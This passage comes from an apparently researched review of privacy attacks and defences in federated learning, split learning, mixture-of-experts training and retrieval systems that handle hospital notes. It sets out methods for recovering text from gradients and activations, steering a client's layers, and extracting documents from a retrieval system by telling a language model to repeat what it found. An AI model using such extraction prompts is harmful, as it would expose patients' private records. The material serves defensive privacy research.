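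Once the server has identified which tokens occur, it has to put them in order. In models that generate text, the second layer's input at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. The server can therefore extend a correct opening one token at a time and check each extension against the second layer's gradient.

The test works as long as the batch contains fewer tokens in total than a token's vector has numbers. *DAGER* reports ROUGE-1 scores above 0.99 on GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and BERT, with batches of up to 128 texts. ROUGE-1 measures how many individual words or tokens the recovered and original texts share. The server only had to follow the protocol and know the weights it had sent out.

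Larger models are in one respect easier to attack, because their token vectors are longer. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token, so a single clinical note of 1,000 tokens would be too long for the test to work. With a model that uses 4,096, the test would work on up to four such notes.

### Longer texts and noisy gradients

Two attacks from 2026 address different weaknesses of DAGER. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) targets batches of long texts. It first picks out likely tokens and assembles them into candidate sentences with a language model's help. It then computes each candidate's gradient and looks for a small set whose gradients add up to the one the hospital sent. This is like working out which items somebody bought from a price list and the total on their supermarket bill.

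Li and Li tested the attack on film reviews of up to 512 tokens, using GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model. From batches of eight reviews, it scored 88% on ROUGE-1, compared with 69% for DAGER. With 16 reviews, it scored 76% to DAGER's 32% on a stricter measure that also takes word order into account. (Li and Li label some of these stricter scores ROUGE-L in one table and ROUGE-2 in another, but both take word order into account.) DAGER recovered single long reviews almost perfectly but struggled when several were mixed together.

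DAGER's other weakness is that its test requires an exact fit. If the hospital adds a little random noise to the gradient, or merely stores it at lower precision, the true tokens no longer lie exactly on the plane and they all fail the test. *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the distance to the plane, adjusts a guessed vector to minimize that distance, and only then looks up the nearest real token.

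Tests of the TIGER attack used a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights and Wikipedia passages cut to 16 tokens each. Without noise, TIGER scored 99% on single passages and 92% on batches of eight. The server had to know the batch size and the length of each passage. On a smaller model that reads text in both directions, TIGER still scored 60% with 16 passages in a batch, although it often put the tokens in the wrong order. Sixteen tokens is about one short sentence, so the test passages were much shorter than a discharge letter.

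### A server that alters the model

None of these attacks requires the server to break the rules. But *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed, using tables of numbers, that a server can separate the records itself if it alters the weights. Such data had seemed safer than text or images because it has no vocabulary to test guesses against, and a wrong reconstruction can look as plausible as a right one.

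The attack uses ReLU, a common rule under which a neuron outputs zero and contributes no gradient whenever its total is negative. In the earlier example of patients (3, 1) and (1, 5), the server gives two neurons the same weights, (1, 0), so both depend only on the first number. It sets the first neuron's bias to −2 and the second's to 0.

The first neuron's total is 1 for patient (3, 1) and −1 for patient (1, 5), so only the first patient affects its gradients. These average (0.75, 0.25) for the weights and 0.25 for the bias, and dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives the first patient's data, (3, 1). The second neuron is active for both patients, so its average gradients are still (1, 1.5) for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. Subtracting the first neuron's gradients from these leaves (0.25, 1.25) and 0.25, and the same division gives the second patient's data, (1, 5).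 This requires the errors to be comparable at both neurons, which the server can arrange by choosing the weights of the later layers.

In practice, the server has to search for biases that separate the patients. It tries a different bias on each neuron, finds which intervals contain records, and divides those intervals further in the next round. It can also confirm that an interval holds a single record by changing the later weights. If there is only one record, the result is always a multiple of that record, but if two are mixed, their proportions change.

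Diana and colleagues attacked a three-layer network trained on 2,048 records from an American income dataset, all in one batch. They recovered every record exactly within 11 rounds. After four rounds, an earlier attack of the same kind had produced about 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to distinguish them.

The table shows one result for each attack, without any defence. The first three percentages are ROUGE-1 scores and the last counts exact records.

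| Source | What the server knows or does | Model | Batch | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DAGER* | Knows the weights | GPT-2, LLaMA-2, BERT | Up to 128 texts, if their total length is within the limit | Over 99% |
| Li and Li | Knows the weights | GPT-J | 8 reviews of up to 512 tokens | 88% |
| Kalikman and colleagues | Knows the weights, the batch size and each text's length | Gemma 3 | 8 passages of 16 tokens | 92% |
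| Diana and colleagues | Chooses the weights and knows the range of each input | Three-layer network | 2,048 table rows | 100% |

A hospital that compared the neurons in the altered model's first layer should spot the alteration fairly easily. In the published version, they all have the same weights, which would not happen in ordinary training. Diana and colleagues assume that hospitals use the weights they receive without looking at them, though they do describe ways to make the later layers look realistic. A more careful attacker might hide the alteration better.

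### Larger batches and more local steps

The simplest defence is to mix more records into each update, which helps against a server that follows the rules. On long film reviews, DAGER's ROUGE-1 score fell from 89% with four reviews in a batch to 69% with eight. The newer attack's score fell only from 94% to 88%, and Li and Li report that it still recovered meaningful text from a batch of 128 reviews. Larger batches do little against a server that isolates records one at a time. Diana and colleagues' attack still worked with 2,048 records in a batch.

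In Li and Li's tests, taking several training steps before sending an update gave little protection, even though the server never saw any single gradient. A client trained GPT-2 on film-review sentences for up to 20 passes over its data before sending anything. The attack scored 99% on ROUGE-1 after two passes and 96% after 20.

This is probably because the steps were small. If the weights hardly move, the gradients at each step are nearly the same, and their sum carries much the same information as the first one. When Li and Li made the steps ten times smaller, the scores rose to almost 100%, which fits this explanation. Larger steps would hide more, but if the hospitals' weights move far between rounds, they may diverge and become harder to average. In FlexOlmo, the extreme case of local training, the hospital takes thousands of steps before sending anything. That leaves almost nothing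 for this kind of attack to use, although finished weights can leak information in other ways.

### Hiding each update in a sum

Federated averaging needs only the average of the hospitals' updates, so the server doesn't need to see each one. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that reveals only their total. In its basic form, each pair of hospitals agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts.

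Suppose hospitals A, B and C want to add 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a random number: 40 for A and B, 15 for A and C, and 62 for B and C. A sends 5 + 40 + 15, or 60. B sends 7 − 40 + 62, or 29. C sends 9 − 15 − 62, or −68. Each message looks random by itself, but the three add up to 21, the correct total, because each random number is added once and subtracted once.

The original protocol takes much more work in large groups, since the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of participants. Ten hospitals form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form almost half a million. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that newer versions connect each participant to only some of the others, which greatly reduces the work per participant. A working protocol must also handle a hospital dropping out halfway, because its random numbers would no longer cancel.

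Secure aggregation is probably the most useful defence, because it hides the individual updates that all these attacks start from. But the server still receives their total, which is also a gradient. If ten hospitals each contribute a batch of eight notes, the server receives in effect one batch of 80, which is within the range that text attacks have handled. The server might recover a note without knowing which hospital it came from, though the note may well name the hospital.

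The protection also fails if all the hospitals but one collude with the server, because they can subtract their own updates from the total and expose the last hospital's. A malicious server could isolate one hospital's update without colluding with any hospital, by sending all the others a model with its neurons switched off so that their gradients are zero. Hospitals can prevent this by checking that they all received the same weights, but that check would not stop a server that sends everyone the same altered model.

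### Masking the parts that leak

Another defence is pruning, which sets the smallest entries of the gradient to zero. Zhu and colleagues recommended it as the most effective defence that leaves the training settings unchanged, but it does not reliably stop the later DAGER attack. In tests reported in *AEGIS*, DAGER still scored between 0.55 and 0.81 on GPT-2 after the defender had removed half of the gradient.

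Pruning fails partly because a transformer leaks data through its embedding table and feedforward layers as well as its attention layers. The embedding table holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. In the simplest case, only the rows for tokens in the batch have a nonzero gradient, so the update reveals which words appear in the notes. The feedforward layers leak data in much the same way as the attention layers.

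The defence in *AEGIS* covers all three. It freezes the attention weights, so they have no gradient to send, and adds noise to every row of the embedding table and to the feedforward gradients. The hospital trains on these same masked gradients. Covering only one of the three is not enough. On GPT-2, freezing attention alone lowered DAGER's score from 1.00 to 0.51, and masking only the embedding table did not lower it at all. Doing both lowered it to 0.03.

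Across nine text-generating models with 124 million to 13 billion weights, the full defence kept DAGER's scores between 0.02 and 0.09. (The paper's summary gives a maximum of 0.005, which its detailed results don't support.) The defended models predicted text about as well as undefended ones, and some did slightly better.

Masking is aimed at attacks that exploit the structure of the gradient, and does less against gradient matching. One gradient-matching attack's score fell only from 0.53 to 0.46 on Wikipedia text and from 0.66 to 0.28 on film reviews, and it rose on dialogue, though these tests used only a few sentences each. The defence also limits what the model can learn. Frozen attention weights cannot adapt to a hospital's notes. At the defence's strongest setting, the feedforward gradients consist entirely of noise, so those layers learn nothing from the notes either. That may be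 acceptable when a hospital only wants to adjust a finished model slightly, but it would rule out training one from scratch.

Guo and colleagues instead have each hospital send the server only a hypernetwork, a second network that generates most of the weights of the hospital's model from a private list of numbers. The hospital keeps the list, so the server doesn't know the weights of the model trained on the data. All the attacks above rely on knowing those weights. The hypernetwork would normally be many times larger than the weights it generates, so Guo and colleagues compress it. They report accuracy close to that of ordinary federated averaging.

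### How much noise is enough?

Adding random noise to every entry of the gradient is the most general defence because it doesn't depend on how the attack works, but it reduces accuracy. Ren and Zhang (2026) explain in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* why training longer doesn't make up for this. As a model improves, its true gradient shrinks but the noise does not, so the weights keep jittering around the best values. The upper limit Ren and Zhang derive for the lasting loss grows with the square of the noise, so doubling the noise quadruples the limit.

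Small amounts of noise may cost very little. Kalikman and colleagues trained Gemma 3 on invented facts and found its accuracy largely unaffected until the noise, measured by its standard deviation, passed 0.01. They then attacked gradients with noise of up to 0.001:

| Noise | One passage | Four passages | Eight passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 94% | 42% | 28% |
| 0.001 | 71% | 28% | 19% |

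Kalikman and colleagues conclude that modest noise should not reassure anyone, and for single passages they are right. The results for larger batches look more hopeful. With eight passages and noise of 0.001, TIGER recovered about a fifth of the tokens, and some of those were probably common words such as "the". The model could have tolerated ten times as much noise, but they did not test the attack at that level. Noise and large batches seem to protect text much better together than either does alone.

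The right amount of noise also depends on the model. With noise of 0.0001, Li and Li recovered only 27% of a single text from GPT-2, whereas TIGER recovered 94% from Gemma 3. The attacks differ, but the gradients may also differ in size, and the same noise hides a small gradient better than a large one.

Researchers disagree about whether noise stops DAGER. Kalikman and colleagues found that any noise they tried reduced its score to zero, while *AEGIS* reports that noise of 0.1 did not fully stop it. The results probably differ because the version in *AEGIS* also reads the embedding table, which Kalikman and colleagues assume the server never sees. If so, a hospital could protect its data much better by not sending updates to that table.

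None of these experiments tests full differential privacy, which also limits how much any one record can contribute before adding noise. A hospital therefore can't use them to determine how much protection a given ε would provide against inversion.

Ren and Zhang propose adding noise only perpendicular to the true gradient, so each step still moves partly in the right direction. They report a better balance of accuracy and protection on images, including chest X-rays. But the method fixes the angle between the true and noisy gradients, and an attacker who knows that angle could in principle use it to check guesses about the data.

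### Do real systems leak as much as laboratory ones?

Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) make the best case for reassurance in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*. Several of them work for Scaleout Systems, a Swedish company that develops federated-learning software. The team argues that well-known attacks on images succeeded because the networks were simplified or the training conditions were unusually favourable. They tested modern image networks against a server that follows the rules, and gave the attacker some help, including the correct label for every image.

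One study tested whether an attack could have worked, as well as running attacks and counting failures. It started from an uninformed guess and moved step by step towards the true image. At each step, it checked whether the move brought the guess's gradient closer to the true image's gradient than random changes of the same size did. If it does not, comparing gradients cannot guide an attacker towards the image, and running the attack for longer would not help.

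Valadi and colleagues tested three object detectors, and all of them resisted reconstruction in ordinary training. One became vulnerable only when clients trained it in a mode meant for making predictions. They conclude that reconstructing images from modern, well-tuned systems is unlikely, even when an update comes from a single image.

This is good evidence about images, but it doesn't carry over to text. Gradient matching relies on a difficult search, which modern image networks make harder. DAGER and its successors instead test tokens against the gradient's structure, which is easier in larger models because their vectors are longer. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to other kinds of data. They also exclude attackers who have learned from similar images what to expect, and servers that alter the model, on the grounds that clients can detect the change. A hospital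 can rely on the exclusion of such servers only if it checks the weights it receives.

Realistic conditions may also protect text, though nobody has tested this as thoroughly. Sixty-four clinical notes of 1,000 tokens each would far exceed DAGER's limit on any of the models discussed here. Secure aggregation would combine the update with those from other hospitals, and a little noise would obscure the remaining detail. I expect an honest-but-curious server would recover little from such an update.

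Even so, a hospital sends updates over many rounds, and an attacker needs only one update that is easy to invert. An average reconstruction score is also a poor measure of harm, because a few recovered words can harm a patient if they include the patient's name and "HIV".

This uncertainty has already affected a real project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended. In Valadi and colleagues' view, a poorly understood risk ended a promising project. They say the authority has since become more favourable to federated learning.

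Two features of the pilot supported the authority's position, however. It had only two participants, so secure aggregation could not hide either provider's update from the other, since each could subtract its own from the total to get the other's. The pilot also used tables of numbers, the kind of data that Diana and colleagues later recovered in full from a network whose weights they controlled.

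## What does split learning reveal to the other party?

Federated learning requires each hospital to train the whole model, which may have billions of weights. In split learning, the hospital runs only the first few layers and a server runs the rest. The hospital keeps its patient notes but sends the output of its layers to the server. For language models, that output reveals almost as much as the notes.

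### Who computes what

Suppose a hospital wants to train a network to recognise pneumonia on X-rays. It runs an X-ray through its own layers and sends the server the output, a list of numbers called activations. The server runs these through the remaining layers and calculates the loss by comparing the resulting probability of pneumonia with the correct label. It then updates its own layers and sends back a gradient with one number per activation, which is all the hospital needs to update its layers.

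In this version, the server also sees the labels. *Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) describes a variant that keeps the labels at the hospital. The server returns the output of its last layer, and the hospital calculates the loss and sends back a gradient. The hospital then has both ends of the network and the server has the middle. If several hospitals take part, they take turns, each passing its updated first layers to the next.

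Early designs relied on the server not knowing the weights of those first layers. Suppose a patient's record is (3, 1) and the hospital's only layer has two neurons, one computing 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 and the other 3 − 1 = 2. The server receives only (7, 2) and can't work out the record unless it knows the weights, which would let it solve the two equations and get (3, 1). Real layers are harder to reverse because they aren't linear, but a hospital that adapts a public language model starts from weights that anyone can download, including the server.

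### Learning to read activations

A server can also train a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct records from their activations. It gets training examples by running its own records through a copy of the hospital's layers. The attack in *Guarding the Middle* (2026) requires the server to know the design of the hospital's layers and have data similar to the hospital's. If the server lacks the weights, it can train a stand-in for those layers, as *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes.

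In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to reconstruct prompts from activations in the middle layer of Llama 3.1, a 32-layer model. The decoder reproduced 61% of prompts exactly when they were short and similar to its training data, but only 13% in a different set of prompts that were also about three times as long. A decoder trained on general text produced nothing meaningful from programming questions. This dependence on similar data gives a hospital limited protection, because the other members of a medical consortium are likely to have plenty of clinical text.

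### A server that steers the hospital's layers

Pasquini and colleagues showed that a malicious server can decode the hospital's activations without knowing the hospital's layers. The hospital updates those layers with whatever gradients the server sends, so the server can train them to produce activations it can already decode.

The server first collects public images of the same kind. It uses them to train one network that turns images into activations and another that turns activations back into images. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the server's activations from the hospital's. It outputs *D*, the estimated probability that activations came from the server's own network. The server then abandons the pneumonia task and sends the hospital gradients of a different loss:

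loss = log(1 − D)

If *D* is 0.1 for the hospital's activations, the loss is −0.11. If *D* rises to 0.9, the loss falls to −2.30. The hospital's layers are learning to imitate the server's network, although the hospital thinks they are learning to recognise pneumonia. Once the imitation is good enough, the server's second network can turn the hospital's activations into approximate X-rays.

Pasquini and colleagues accurately reconstructed digits, clothing, handwritten characters and celebrities' faces. Digits took about 1,000 training steps and faces about 3,000. The server could use a different collection of faces as its public data, and it could usually reconstruct a digit even if its own data had no examples of it. Cutting the network deeper, so that the hospital ran more layers, mainly slowed the attack. Keeping the labels at the hospital didn't help either, because the server could send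 back fake outputs that made the hospital's loss fall as expected.

One early defence penalises activations for carrying information about the input. The hospital and server together minimise

α₁ × distance correlation + α₂ × task loss

where distance correlation measures how strongly the activations depend on the records, and α₁ and α₂ set the balance. Pasquini and colleagues thought this might offer reasonable protection against a server that only watches. A malicious server could defeat it by multiplying its own loss by 25, which drowned out the penalty. Without that trick, a large enough penalty did stop the attack, but it also stopped the network from learning anything useful.

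*SplitGuard* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) soon introduced an effective test that the hospital can run during training to detect the attack, although detection had also seemed difficult because the hospital never sees the whole network. *SplitOut* (2023) uses outlier detection for the same purpose. These tests work against steering, but a later attack called SDAR doesn't need to steer. According to *LightSplit* (2026), SDAR reconstructs data as well as the steering attack does, even though the server follows the rules throughout. It uses information about the hospital's data that the server's layers retain from training alongside the hospital's. A detector has nothing to find because the server sends only honest gradients.

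### Labels in the gradients

Sometimes one organisation has the records and another has the labels. Suppose a laboratory holds blood tests and runs the first layers, while a clinic holds the diagnoses and runs the rest. The laboratory never receives a diagnosis, but it does receive gradients that depend on the diagnoses. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the gradient at the network's final score is

p − y

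where *p* is the predicted probability of disease and *y* is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for those who don't. If 5% of patients have the disease, an untrained network may soon learn to predict 0.05 for everyone. The gradient is then −0.95 for a patient with the disease and 0.05 for a patient without it. These differ in sign, and one is 19 times as large as the other. Both differences carry back through the layers to the laboratory.

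*Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (2021) tested two attacks that infer labels from the size and direction of gradients. The datasets included images of skin lesions. Without protection, both attacks scored about 1 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A defence called Marvell, which adds specially shaped noise to the gradients, could reduce the scores to about 0.5.

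Marvell protects only the gradients, but labels also leak through activations. In *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024), a language model learned to classify the sentiment of texts as positive or negative while the labels stayed with their owner. During training, both the gradients and the activations separated into two clusters, one for each label, so protecting only one of them would still expose the labels. The attack in *Similarity-based Label Inference Attack against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (2022) infers labels from the similarity of activations, so it can continue after training, when there are no more gradients.

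### Does depth hide text?

A hidden state is a language model's list of activations for one token. A server with a copy of the hospital's layers can use hidden states to rebuild a text from left to right, much as DAGER does with gradients. The server tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, keeps the one that produces the hidden state it received, and then does the same for the second. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token note takes at most 5 million trials.

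*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different hidden states, so in principle each hidden state matches only one prompt. It also introduces SipIt, an algorithm that recovers prompts one token at a time. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested their own method on the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Its errors were mostly in common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. In a comparison on 100 prompts, SipIt recovered all of them.

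Dong and colleagues attacked different layers of a larger model, Llama 2, using prompts of up to 63 tokens. The token score in the table combines how many of the recovered tokens were correct and how many of the original tokens were recovered.

| Layer, out of 32 | Token score | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 53% |
| 8 | 83% | 48% |
| 16 | 69% | 32% |
| 24 | 75% | 27% |
| 32 | 56% | 4% |

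Cutting the model deeper makes the attack harder, but the GPT-2 results suggest that this is because the search becomes harder, and a better search could undo the benefit. The token score also didn't fall steadily with depth, and was higher at layer 24 than at layer 16. A long prompt offered little protection either. Dong and colleagues recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle of Llama 3 with a token score of 87%. A deeper cut also makes the hospital do more of the computing, which defeats much of the purpose of splitting the model.

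Newer attacks are simpler. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan and Wang (2026) adjust a random guess, as in gradient matching, but compare activations instead of gradients and then look up the nearest real tokens. They tested the attack on patients' questions to doctors, with the model's first five layers on the patient's device. It recovered at least 98% of the tokens from Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 30 billion weights, and 92% from the smallest Falcon3 model.

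During training, the server also has the gradients. A language model's label is the next token, so label inference becomes another way to read the text. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, measured how much gradients add to the leakage on 32-token passages, with GPT-2 split in the middle. Activations alone revealed 94.2% of tokens, and adding gradients raised this to 97.4%. The share of passages recovered without error rose much more, from 14% to 38%, which is roughly what multiplying the per-token probabilities would give (0.942³² ≈ 0.15 and 0.974³² ≈ 0.43).

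In that experiment, the attacker had only the public version of the hospital's layers. Giving it the hospital's trained weights raised recovery from activations by less than one percentage point. But the hospital's stand-in had trained on just 128 short passages, so its weights had probably changed very little. More training may make the text harder to recover. When Dong and colleagues attacked models that other developers had adapted from Llama 3, their token scores were at most 43%, even after they had trained their copy to imitate the target. A decoder trained on Llama 3.1 was less affected by such changes, scoring up to 79% on Llama 3.

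Clinical notes may be especially exposed. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) reports that one attack on GPT-2 recovered every token of a set of templated clinical notes, compared with 63% of Wikipedia text. The perfect score is less alarming than it sounds because template phrases are easy to guess and often harmless, but the attack also recovered the text filled into the templates.

### What does noise cost?

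A hospital can add random noise to its activations to make its text harder to recover, but the noise can also make the answers worse because the server's layers use those activations. With noise of 0.1 on the smallest Qwen3 model, Fan and Wang still recovered 87% of the tokens in general questions. Noise of 1 reduced this to 3% but also ruined the answers. When asked why some people enjoy being scared, the model produced a passage about whether an investment would be profitable.

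Dong and colleagues found much the same with noise added to the model's input. A small amount of noise reduced accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions to below 40% (guessing would give 25%) but hardly affected the attack. They also tried differential privacy. At an ε of 5,000, which guarantees almost no privacy, the model lost only a little accuracy and the decoder worked as well as before. A much smaller ε made the model almost useless.

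Choosing what to remove works better than adding noise at random. Fan and Wang's defence, PriPert, sets activations to zero in the pattern that should disrupt reconstruction most. With 70% of activations removed, their attack recovered 18% of the tokens in patients' questions, compared with 73% when they removed the smallest activations. They report only a small loss in answer quality. This is the most promising result for a defence that needs no special hardware, but Fan and Wang tested it against their own attack, and a decoder trained on PriPert's output might recover more.

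Another defence, secret mixup, blends each real activation with a decoy from earlier training data. Politis and Pappas still recovered 83–91% of tokens, including at least 94% of numbers and about half to two-thirds of names, although they recovered at most 1.5% of passages exactly. For a hospital, a note with a few wrong words is still a serious leak if the date of birth and test results are correct. The defence also increased perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text, by 27–32%.

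The server can also learn to tell decoys from real data. *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy* (Politis and Pappas, 2026) describes an experiment in which a client sent whole rows of decoy activations alongside the real ones. The decoys played no part in the loss, so their gradients were exactly zero and the server could pick them out every time. Limiting the size of the gradients and adding noise fixed this with very little harm to the model, but hid only which rows were real. In a separate test, seven defences based on noise or rounding all still leaked information about the text.

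Adding noise doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the noise can be removed later. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to data before sending it to an untrusted processor and cancels the noise afterwards inside an enclave, so the hospital has to trust the hardware instead.

### Activations compared with federated updates

A server generally learns more from split learning than from federated learning. A federated update combines a whole batch of records, and secure aggregation can combine it further with updates from other hospitals. In split learning, the server receives separate activations for each record and knows which hospital sent them. Receiving only the sum of these activations wouldn't work, because the server has to process each record separately. Text attacks on federated updates work poorly once a batch contains too many tokens, but a long note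 in split learning doesn't get this protection because it isn't mixed with other records.

Federated learning also gives hospitals a copy of the whole model, so they can check whether it is learning the agreed task, but it requires far more computing than split learning. Neither method fully protects a hospital from the other contributors. Pasquini and colleagues adapted an attack on federated learning so that one malicious participant in split learning could generate typical examples of the others' images.

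Federated learning and split learning differ most after training. A hospital that has taken part in federated learning can run the finished model on its own machines without sending anything to the server. With a split model, the hospital sends new activations to the server every time a doctor asks a question. Those activations contain information about patients, including patients whose records were never in the training data.

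## How much of the data leaks through trained experts and their answers?

A hospital that hands over a finished expert sends no activations and no gradients from individual batches, so most attacks on federated and split learning have little to exploit. But the expert's weights were trained on the hospital's notes, so anyone who holds the weights or can query the expert can learn something about the notes. How much they learn depends on the training, how often a passage occurs in the notes, and what the attacker can compare the expert with.

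### FlexOlmo's extraction test

Shi and colleagues tested whether FlexOlmo would reproduce its training data. They used the mathematics collection because it was the smallest of the seven and its expert was trained on it three times instead of once, which makes memorisation more likely. They took 10,000 documents, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and had it generate the next 256. They did this ten times per document, sampling tokens with some randomness. A document counted as extracted if any of the ten attempts was at least 90% similar to the original, measured by how many small edits would turn one into the other.

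| Model | Documents extracted |
|---|---|
| Public model, which had not trained on the mathematics data | 0.1% |
| FlexOlmo, including the mathematics expert | 0.7% |
| Mathematics expert as a standalone model | 1.6% |
| Model deliberately overfitted to a small dataset | 60% |

The last row is a check that the test can detect memorisation, using a model that had gone through its data 100 times. The 0.1% in the first row isn't a leak, because some openings, such as the start of a times table, have only one likely continuation.

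Merging the expert with others more than halved the extraction rate, perhaps because the other experts also influence each token. This helps protect the data from users, who can only query the merged model. The host has the expert's weights and can run them without the others, so the 1.6% rate for the expert alone is a better guide to what the host could extract.

Shi and colleagues conclude that extracting a substantial part of the data is difficult, and that FlexOlmo suits owners who can accept a small leak. They expect their other datasets to leak less than the math data did. A hospital's notes could easily leak more, because a hospital has much less text and might train on it for far more than three passes.

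The test also counts only long copies as leaks. If the model wrote 256 tokens that were wrong except for a patient's name and HIV result, the test would record no leak. The test also used only one simple attack, supplying the opening and letting the model continue. In Ronaghi and colleagues' study of family-practice notes, better-informed prompts drew out far more. Even at 1.6%, about 6,000 notes would leak from a collection of 378,035.

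### Comparing an expert with the public model

FlexOlmo's experts all start from the same public model, which gives an attacker a useful baseline. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, score a passage by how much training raised its probability:

score = log P(passage | trained model) − log P(passage | public model)

A stock phrase such as "negative for chest pain" is likely under both models and scores about 0. A passage that training made ten times as likely scores 2.3. The subtraction removes the effect of ordinary language patterns and leaves the effect of the private data.

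The Google researchers tested this score on a 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 that they had adapted to company emails. They used low-rank adapters, the small add-ons that FlexMoRE uses in place of FlexOlmo's full-size experts. They planted 3,000 invented emails in the training data and held back 3,000 similar ones. When each planted email appeared ten times, the score perfectly separated planted from held-back emails of the most unusual kind.

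This is surprising, because adapters can greatly reduce such leaks. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) also compares a trained model with its public version. On GPT-2 and a set of news articles, its attack detected 82.6% of training records when training changed all the weights, but only 1.5% with adapters. Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A small adapter has little room to store an odd passage that appears once in the training data, but ten appearances may be enough. Since clinical notes contain so much copied text, a hospital shouldn't assume that an adapter will protect its patients.

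A hospital could instead keep the expert and release only the text it writes. Mitchell and colleagues simulated this by having their adapted model write 100,000 emails and training a second model on them. If a planted email had influenced the released text even slightly, the second model might assign it a higher probability than the public model did. This attack identified many planted emails and completed the endings of some, although it worked much less well than attacks that used the weights. Keeping the weights private therefore reduces the leak but doesn't stop it. The test was severe, because planted emails made up 6.4% of the training data.

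### What the router row reveals

A FlexOlmo contributor also hands over its row of the router. Because the row starts as an average embedding of the contributor's documents, it shows the host roughly what they are about. For example, a host could embed public articles on different diseases and see which come closest to the row.

An exact average can also expose a single record to someone who knows all the others. Suppose one entry of the row averages 0.3 over 1,000 notes, and an attacker knows that the values for 999 of them add up to 299.2. The total must be 300, so the remaining note's value is 0.8.

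In MetaMoE, a competitor to FlexOlmo, Jiang and colleagues propose diluting the row with public documents. If the hospital has *N* notes and adds *m* public stand-ins,

row = N / (N + m) × private average + m / (N + m) × public average

With 1,000 notes averaging 0.6 and 500 stand-ins averaging 0.3, the entry becomes 0.5. Jiang and colleagues assume that the host knows the stand-ins but not *N*. The host then can't calculate the notes' average, which would be 0.7 if the hospital had 500 notes and 0.55 if it had 2,000.

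This protection is weak. A host could often estimate *N* from the number of patients a hospital treats. Rearranging the formula also shows how little the host is missing:

private average = row + (m / N) × (row − public average)

The only unknown is *m*/*N*, which is close to zero for a large hospital. With 378,035 private notes and 500 stand-ins, the private notes would account for 99.9% of the average, so the row would barely differ from the undiluted row it is meant to hide. Jiang and colleagues also prove that replacing one note can change the row only slightly, but without random noise, even a slight change is visible.

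Their comparison with FlexOlmo is also somewhat unfair, because it ignores the later training of FlexOlmo's row. And the proofs cover only the row. Both designs also hand over the expert's weights, which contain far more numbers, and MetaMoE offers no guarantee for those. (Users have a separate reason to worry about routers, since *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) warns that a record of which experts a model chose can expose the user's question.)

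### Extracting documents from a database

In federated retrieval, the hospital's notes never enter the weights, but they can appear word for word in an answer. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compared six ways to exploit this, using databases that included company emails and patients' questions to doctors.

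Five of the six attacks use two-part questions. One part steers the search towards particular documents, and the other tells the language model to repeat what the search found. The attacker keeps changing the first part to reach new documents. The best attack aims each question as far as possible from the documents it has already extracted, and 61% of the documents it retrieved were new.

The 61% is the share of retrieved documents that were distinct, not the share of the database that the attack obtained. If an attacker asks 200 questions and each retrieves ten documents, about 1,220 of the 2,000 retrieved would be distinct. That would be most of a database of 2,000 notes but only 0.3% of one with 400,000, so limiting the number of questions protects a large hospital better than a small clinic.

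Qi and colleagues tested four defences. One rejects questions that seem intended to extract documents, and another ignores documents that aren't similar enough to the question. The third instructs the language model to withhold private details, and the fourth instructs it to summarise what it finds.

The similarity rule reduced the best attack's figure from 61% to 24%. A stricter rule stopped nearly all the attacks but also made honest users miss many relevant documents. Two attacks on a Vietnamese medical database made the model repeat at least 99% of the retrieved text, and summarising cut this to between 4% and 13%.

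The sixth attack uses ordinary-looking questions on related subjects, choosing the next ones based on the answers, and never requests a copy of the text. The filter for suspicious questions missed it, and the similarity rule barely hindered it. In the Vietnamese database, its answers copied only about 2% of the retrieved text. A publisher might accept that, since its articles would remain mostly uncopied, but a hospital has less reason to, because a paraphrase can reveal a diagnosis as clearly as the original note.

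These tests used GPT-4o and other models now well behind the best, so current systems may refuse more often or follow a clever instruction more faithfully. Among the models tested, the more capable ones copied more.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Filters work against the attacks their designers thought of. Differential privacy limits what any attack can learn about one record, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for one record. A randomised training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

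Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

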